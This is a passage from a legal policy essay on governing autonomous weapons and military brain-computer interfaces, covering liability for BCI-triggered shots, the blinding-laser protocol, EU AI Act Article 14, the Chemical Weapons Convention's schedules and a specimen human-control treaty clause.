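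An unconscious soldier cannot switch off an implant. If it keeps transmitting by itself, that is arguably not a hostile act by the soldier, who should therefore keep the protection due to the wounded. Captors also have milder options than the killing or forced surgery that Enemark fears. A small implant would usually depend on a stronger radio in a helmet or vehicle. Captors could remove that radio and block the remaining signal by jamming it or using a shielded room. Doctors may find treatment harder because they will not have the device's manual. Lubell and Al-Khateeb ask whether captors would have to request information from the enemy, perhaps through the ICRC.

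An army might also attack implants with an electromagnetic pulse or malicious code, which could disable hundreds at once and perhaps cause brain damage. The law prohibits weapons that cause more suffering than a legitimate military aim requires. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner compare an implant with a tank, whose destruction may lawfully inflict terrible injuries on the crew. If overloading implants were the only way to counter enhanced soldiers, the injuries might count as necessary. But states banned blinding lasers partly out of horror at permanent blindness, and deliberate brain damage could provoke the same reaction. The pulse might also injure people the law protects, such as medics and wounded soldiers with implants.

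Enhancement can reduce a soldier's existing legal protection. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary corrective lenses. It would probably not cover a soldier with an optical implant.

### Responsibility for a shot

The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, normally requires a perpetrator to act with intent and knowledge. A soldier who uses an active BCI to shoot a civilian deliberately meets this standard as clearly as one who pulls a trigger. If the decoder turned a stray thought into a command, the soldier did not intend the shot. With a reactive device, the soldier may have intended only to switch it on. Under the Statute's general rule, a person who did not mean to cause a consequence must have been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and knowing that it might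 occur is not enough. A soldier who knew that the device was wrong one time in ten could therefore escape conviction for a shot it fired in error.

The state would still be responsible for the breach, and a commander who sent the device into a crowded street might also be criminally liable. Lubell and Al-Khateeb think BCIs could increase commanders' responsibility. A commander who receives live data from soldiers' brains may see signs of an impending crime, and could then hardly claim to have had no warning. If commanders could stimulate soldiers' brains or release hormones in their bodies, doing so might amount to giving an order, which could reduce the soldier's own guilt.

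Enemies or criminals could also interfere with the signals. In a 2013 experiment at the University of Washington, a researcher used the internet to move a colleague's hand. If an intruder moved a soldier's finger in this way, the soldier would have a defence like automatism, which excuses involuntary movements. The defence would be hard to prove or disprove without reliable records, and soldiers might claim interference that never happened. Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, calls for devices that resist hacking and let users override them unconditionally. But an override that works through the hacked device would be useless, so the soldier needs a physical way to disconnect the device.

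The question of how far enhancement can excuse a mistake has already arisen with drugs. In 2002 an American F-16 pilot in Afghanistan bombed Canadian soldiers during a firing exercise, killing four and wounding eight. The pilots involved argued that their superiors had told them to take amphetamines. This defence failed in disciplinary proceedings because the pilots had broken the rules of engagement, though some doctors thought the drug had probably contributed.

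Armies have long used drugs to keep people awake. Britain gave its aircrews Benzedrine in the Second World War, and the United States and France have approved modafinil, a narcolepsy drug. Because such drugs do not harm an enemy, Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner do not regard them as weapons. They can improve human control by keeping an operator alert during long shifts, but they can also impair judgement, and an army may be relying on them to avoid paying for a second crew. Exoskeletons, which help soldiers carry heavy loads, hardly affect the decision to attack unless they carry a weapon or steer its aim.

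### Rules for neurotechnology

No treaty specifically covers military brain-computer interfaces, but Additional Protocol I requires its states parties to review interfaces that control weapons, and human rights law limits what armies may do to their own soldiers. In *Neurotechnology & the law* (September 2026), Lloyd and Lambert still saw difficult questions about combatant status, command responsibility and criminal liability. Most new rules have come from outside military law. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and UNESCO adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025.

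The CCW expert group's work probably does not fill the gap. A gun with an active BCI falls outside paragraph 25, as any remotely controlled gun does, because an operator has to intervene. With a reactive BCI, the operator's brain recognizes the target, so a government could argue that the operator has intervened even though the operator decided nothing. If that argument were accepted, the requirement of control and human judgement would not apply to the device that most clearly separates a human signal from a human decision. Afina asked in 2019 whether the CCW group could take up neurotechnology.

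Gielas considers a complete ban on military BCIs disproportionate because it could hold back treatments for paralysis and brain disease. The protocol on blinding lasers shows that states can ban one dangerous use of a technology without banning the technology itself. Gielas mentions invasive devices and the direct control of weapons as possible targets for a narrow ban. A ban on invasive devices would protect soldiers from surgery and from the worst problems of capture, but a reactive headband could still fire a gun. A ban on direct control of weapons would prevent that, but it would also prohibit active devices that leave the decision with the soldier.

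Governments could act without waiting for a treaty. Gielas suggests making research grants and purchases conditional on rigorous trials, and having independent boards certify devices that demonstrably reduce harm to civilians. For a BCI, such trials would have to report missed targets and false alarms separately and include pictures of people the law protects, such as a farmer with a rifle or a soldier with raised hands. Under another proposal, patent offices would flag risky inventions early, but examiners have little expertise in security or ethics, and armies do not always patent what they build.

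## Drafting a standard that holds for future technologies

A reactive headset and a self-spreading program can take the decision to attack away from a person, but neither fits easily under rules that governments wrote with drones and missiles in mind. The CCW group now has two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, and armies will have to apply it to equipment not yet designed.

To account for future technologies, drafters can write a fixed rule and accept that it will become outdated, or write an open standard that later readers apply to new cases. They can define a weapon by what it does or by what its owner intends, and put details in an annex that is easier to amend than the treaty. They can also schedule regular reviews or leave each state to check its own new weapons. Most treaties combine some of these approaches.

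### Fixed rules: the ban on blinding lasers

When Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject of blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes how that changed in 1995. A Chinese company marketed a laser partly as a way to injure enemy soldiers' eyes, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted one that could blind people a kilometre away. The United States dropped its opposition to a ban three weeks before the CCW's first review conference opened, and governments settled the text there in four half-day sessions.

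Governments agreed quickly because the ban was narrow. The ICRC had proposed prohibiting blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the means, but several governments would accept only a ban that named the weapon. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) therefore covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. France took "specifically" to mean exclusively, Britain preferred "primarily", and the United States thought blinding need only be one of the laser's functions. The ICRC persuaded them to write the American meaning into the text. The test had to depend on design because armies also use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and many of these can blind. A test of capability, like the one in paragraph 25, would have banned them too.

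Because the protocol is worded precisely, it would not cover a device that blinded soldiers with microwaves, or with malicious code sent to an implanted eye. It also protects only "unenhanced vision", which probably leaves out soldiers with optical implants.

The protocol also treats sight below 20/200 as seriously disabling, a threshold that experts had warned against. A person with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what a normally sighted person sees at 200. An eye specialist told delegates that this scale measures blur, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. The delegates kept the threshold because it was the only internationally recognised one, but added a description of irreversible and disabling loss.

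Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* objects to banning particular technologies at all. In the debate over blinding lasers, the ICRC had argued that no prosthetic device could replace sight. If medicine disproves that, armies will still be barred from using a laser that blinds but allowed to use one that kills. This is a fair criticism, but it is a weaker argument against fixed rules in general, because an outdated ban does little harm when armies have other ways to do the same job.

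Campaigners have treated the protocol banning blinding lasers as a model. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* urged CCW delegates to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone had built them. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that the laser ban worked because armies lost little by accepting it. They knew what they were giving up, and could often achieve the same aim with devices that dazzle people temporarily. Crootof combined two historical studies to list twelve conditions that favour a successful ban, and found that only one, pressure from civil society, clearly held for autonomous weapons.

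The September characterisation has since partly resolved Crootof's complaint that nobody could tell what a ban would cover, but not the complaint that outsiders could not detect violations. Crootof's reasoning is weakest against the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which is much narrower than the ban campaigners wanted in 2015 and would leave armies many other ways to attack enemy soldiers.

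### Open standards: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known civilian duty of human oversight. Under Article 14, developers must design "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or some police work, so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or a similar procedure. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use.

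"Effectively" is as open as "context-appropriate" in the rolling text, but Article 14 is firmer in two ways. Regulators can inspect a developer's documents and impose fines, and the article adds a fixed rule for software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Governments may waive this rule for police and border work if they consider it disproportionate, which removes many of the cases where a false match would do the most harm.

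The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company must therefore build the oversight into face recognition it sells to a city's police, but not into a similar program it makes only for an army. The article can still serve as a drafting model. A side event at the CCW group's September session, listed by UNODA, compared the Act with a South Korean law to see how states could put "human judgment and control" into practice.

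Article 14, however, is of little use yet as a test of open standards, because no court has had to decide what "effectively" requires. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported. The delay also shows that a legislature able to update its rules quickly can use the same speed to suspend them.

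### Purposes and lists: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a very broad definition with a list of chemicals. The definition, published by the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities consistent with that purpose. This test, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, covers chemicals invented after governments signed the treaty. The reference to quantities also gives inspectors something to measure, since a laboratory may need a few grams of a nerve agent for medical research but has no peaceful use for a tonne.

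The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex with three schedules of chemicals, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. UNIDIR (2022) examines what happened when this list fell behind. In March 2018 an attacker in the United Kingdom used a novichok, a type of nerve agent that the schedules did not mention. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition that October and the parties adopted it on 27 November 2019. It took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

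During those 27 months the use of novichoks as weapons was already illegal, because the general definition covered them. The gap affected only declarations and inspections. A definition that consisted only of a list would have left novichoks lawful until the parties amended it.

The annex is easier to change than the treaty. A technical change takes effect without a vote if the OPCW's Executive Council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. Otherwise, the full conference decides. Even so, the update was incomplete. The agent used to poison the Russian politician Alexei Navalny in August 2020, two months after the new entries took effect, apparently belonged to a family of novichoks they did not cover. The update also added some carbamates, nerve agents with a different chemistry. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* explains that the original list probably omitted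 them because the United States had researched them but never made them into weapons.

An accurate list does not ensure that states comply with the convention. UNIDIR also asks whether the amendment solved the convention's problems or only masked them for a time, since the parties were accusing each other of violations while they agreed on the text.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could copy this structure by putting a general duty in the body and details in an annex, such as how many error-free trials a recognition system needs or how old target information may be. The articles would have to state that the annex does not limit the general duty, or an army would soon argue that whatever the annex omits is allowed. But the general-purpose criterion does not transfer well to autonomous weapons. Few armies admit to wanting poison, so it was easy to presume against it, whereas many openly want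 weapons that choose their own targets. A large quantity of a chemical can also raise suspicion, but software has no comparable measure.

### Amendments, reviews and national checks

Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980) allows any party to propose an amendment or a new protocol. If a majority of the parties, and at least 18, agree, the UN Secretary-General must call a conference. With 128 parties, a majority is 65, so the 70 that supported negotiations in September 2026 could on paper obtain a conference without the consent of Russia or the United States. Adopting a protocol, however, would still require consensus. Supporting negotiations is also a smaller commitment than forcing a meeting that the major military powers might refuse to take seriously.

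A new protocol takes effect six months after 20 states accept it and binds only those that do. An amendment to a protocol follows the same path, and only states bound by that protocol may adopt it. This lets willing states go ahead, but it can leave two armies on the same battlefield under different versions of one rule. The process can also be slow. In 1995 delegations agreed that the laser protocol should also apply in civil wars, but they left this out of the text because the parallel talks on mines had broken down. According to the ICRC's *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its Protocols*, an amendment made the extension formal only in 2001.

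The convention originally did little to guarantee regular review. A party could request a conference if none had met in the first ten years, and the parties only later began meeting about every five years. A scheduled meeting does not ensure a review, as the November 2026 conference showed.

When treaty reviews require consensus, the outcome depends heavily on what happens if the parties fail to agree. Suppose a treaty exempts guns that fire only at incoming missiles. If the exemption is permanent, a single state that benefits from it can keep it forever, even after those guns start firing at small aircraft as well. If it expires after five years unless the parties renew it, the states that want it have to explain why it is still safe. A hostile state could then block renewal of a sensible exemption out of spite, so the parties might allow a majority to renew it.

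A non-binding text is easier to revise. Cottier's (2023) report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems*, proposed a code of conduct that states could update regularly until they agreed on a treaty. If the CCW made no progress, the Council, a human rights organisation of European states, could start the work itself. States can add new test methods to a code within months, but a state that ignores the code breaks no law.

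National legal review is the quickest option because it needs no negotiation. A state that buys a BCI-controlled gun must check it against all of international law, including treaties that predate BCIs. But reviewers can only apply existing law. A legal memorandum from about 1988 on lasers as antipersonnel weapons, reproduced in the ICRC's casebook, treated the failure of Sweden's proposals as a sign that a ban had no international support. About seven years later, governments adopted one. The memorandum may have been right about the law of its time. A reviewer today could likewise approve a weapon that leaves no room for human judgement if no rule clearly requires it.

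### A specimen clause

The following clause is the author's illustration and comes from no government's proposal:

> In any attack in which a machine identifies, selects or engages a target, a named person must:
>
> (a) judge, on current information, that the attack will comply with international humanitarian law;
>
> (b) be able to foresee the system's effects and keep them within limits that the system cannot widen;
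>
> (c) be able to stop the system where feasible; and
>
> (d) answer for the result.

The clause defines its scope by function. Because it joins the three functions with "or", it also covers decision-support systems, which paragraph 25 leaves out. It requires a named person rather than just a chain of command, which every army already has. Under (b), a munition may shrink its own search area but not enlarge it. "Answer for" means explaining the decision to investigators and accepting whatever liability the law attaches to it. The phrase does not make anyone a criminal for an accident that nobody could have foreseen, and the state must still pay for a breach.

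| System | Where the clause is clear | Where it is unclear | Amendment that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Met if the crew sees the target and can call off the attack | Whether to name the pilot, the commander or the analyst who found the target | Name whoever approves the particular target |
| Automatic air defence | Met if the crew switches it on against missiles over an empty sea | How long the judgement at switch-on stays current | Make the judgement lapse after a set time, or when air traffic changes |
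| The commander's loitering munition | Broken on a road that families use in similar lorries | Whether stopping it was "feasible" if the army bought it without a link | Judge feasibility at the time of purchase as well as at launch |
| Decision-support system | Broken if the operator approves without looking | How recent and how independent the information must be | Require a dated source that the machine did not use |
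| Self-spreading malware | Broken by a program like NotPetya, if releasing it is an attack | Whether destroying software counts as an attack | Apply (b) to any operation expected to disable computers |
| Reactive BCI | Met if it fires only at unmanned drones over an empty sea | Whether the soldier has judged an attack by recognising a target | State that an involuntary response is not a judgement |

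Like other open standards, the clause is clearest in extreme cases. It allows the drone with an attentive crew and forbids an operator from giving approval without looking. Most of the doubt comes from the words "current", "feasible" and "attack", and each needs a different kind of revision.

The term "current" needs numerical limits, which belong in an annex. A crew that switches its gun to automatic at noon may know where every airliner is, but that information is useless by six in the evening. The parties could set a limit of one hour near civilian flight routes and a longer one on the high seas, then revise both as sensors improve. A similar limit on the age of target data might have mattered in Minab, where planners relied on a record that was years out of date. A time limit alone would not be enough, because an officer could renew an old entry every month by copying it. The amendment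 therefore calls for a separate source.

No number would settle the case of the commander's launch, because nobody had seen the lorry when the commander judged the road. On that point the clause only restates the dispute between the ICRC and Sari over whether a person can verify a target in advance. The ICRC's fixed rule, which limits targets to military objectives by nature, would decide many of these cases, but it would also forbid some launches that would have harmed nobody.

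The treaty should specify who may rely on the word "feasible". A commander cannot stop a munition after launch if it has no communications link. But if the defence ministry could have included a link and left it out to save money, the treaty should not let the state use that choice as an excuse. The amendment would still allow munitions without a link for missions where any link would fail.

The meaning of "attack" affects the treaty's scope, so it should not be changed in an annex. States that accept technical updates without a vote would not accept a technical committee's decision to bring cyber operations into a weapons treaty. Even if the change were made in the main text, governments that count an operation as an attack only when it causes physical damage would probably resist it. The table therefore extends only paragraph (b) to operations that disable computers. An army would have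 to limit how far a program can spread, but a person would not have to judge every server it reaches.

Under the amendment on reactive BCIs, the law would treat the headset's shots as fired by a machine, so whoever switched the device on would need current information good enough to cover every shot it might fire. Without the amendment, a soldier could claim to have judged each shot by noticing the target.

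The two-way interface that Enemark fears would defeat the clause. If a pilot experienced the machine's proposal as their own thought, there would still be a named person and a deliberate order, but nobody could tell whether the pilot or the machine had made the judgment. Rewording the clause seems unlikely to solve this. A fixed ban on sending target proposals directly into the brain would solve it, and governments could agree on one now, while no army would have to give anything up.

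### The state as judge in its own case

The strongest objection to such a clause is that each state would decide for itself whether its information was current and its limits good enough. Austria told the preparatory meeting in September that without legal clarity there would be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations transcript. Some governments, including Russia, clearly want to decide for themselves. Türkiye said, according to another United Nations transcript, that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data.

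Open-ended terms do make a breach easier to disguise. A government that launches munitions over a busy road can claim that its information was current, and outsiders have little evidence to dispute this. If the treaty had banned autonomous attacks on lorries, photographs of the wreckage and the weapon would be strong evidence of a breach.

But fixed rules still leave states to judge their own compliance. The laser protocol has no article on compliance. Austria proposed, with strong support from India, that parties should at least consult each other about problems, but the conference ran out of time. Nobody polices the ban, yet Crootof wrote twenty years later that no party had ever violated it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, detailed lists and a permanent organisation, but its parties still accuse each other of using poison. Compliance seems to depend more on what states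 gain by cheating than on how exact the wording is. Since autonomous weapons are useful, governments will be tempted to stretch whatever wording they adopt, including the definition. In 2018, for example, Britain interpreted a category to exclude its own ship's guns.

Armies accept words such as "excessive" and "feasible" in existing law partly because they leave room for judgement, and a treaty that left none would probably lose the states whose weapons matter most. Drafters should therefore decide which judgements to leave open. They can ban a few of the worst cases outright, and the ICRC's two proposed bans are the most developed. For everything else, they can require a state to record its judgements before it knows how an attack will turn out.

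The main reason to require a named person and dated information is that investigators can check them. A state can answer the question of whether control was "appropriate" with a general argument, but if asked who judged the attack, when, and from what source, it has to give a name, a time and a document or admit that it has none. Parties to the CCW's amended protocol on mines already meet every year and report on how they carry it out. Parties to a protocol on autonomous weapons could use the same meetings to compare the limits that their armies set for similar roads, without disclosing source code. A state could still lie in its report, but it would then have to keep the lie consistent with its logs, its training manuals and the accounts of the people it had named.
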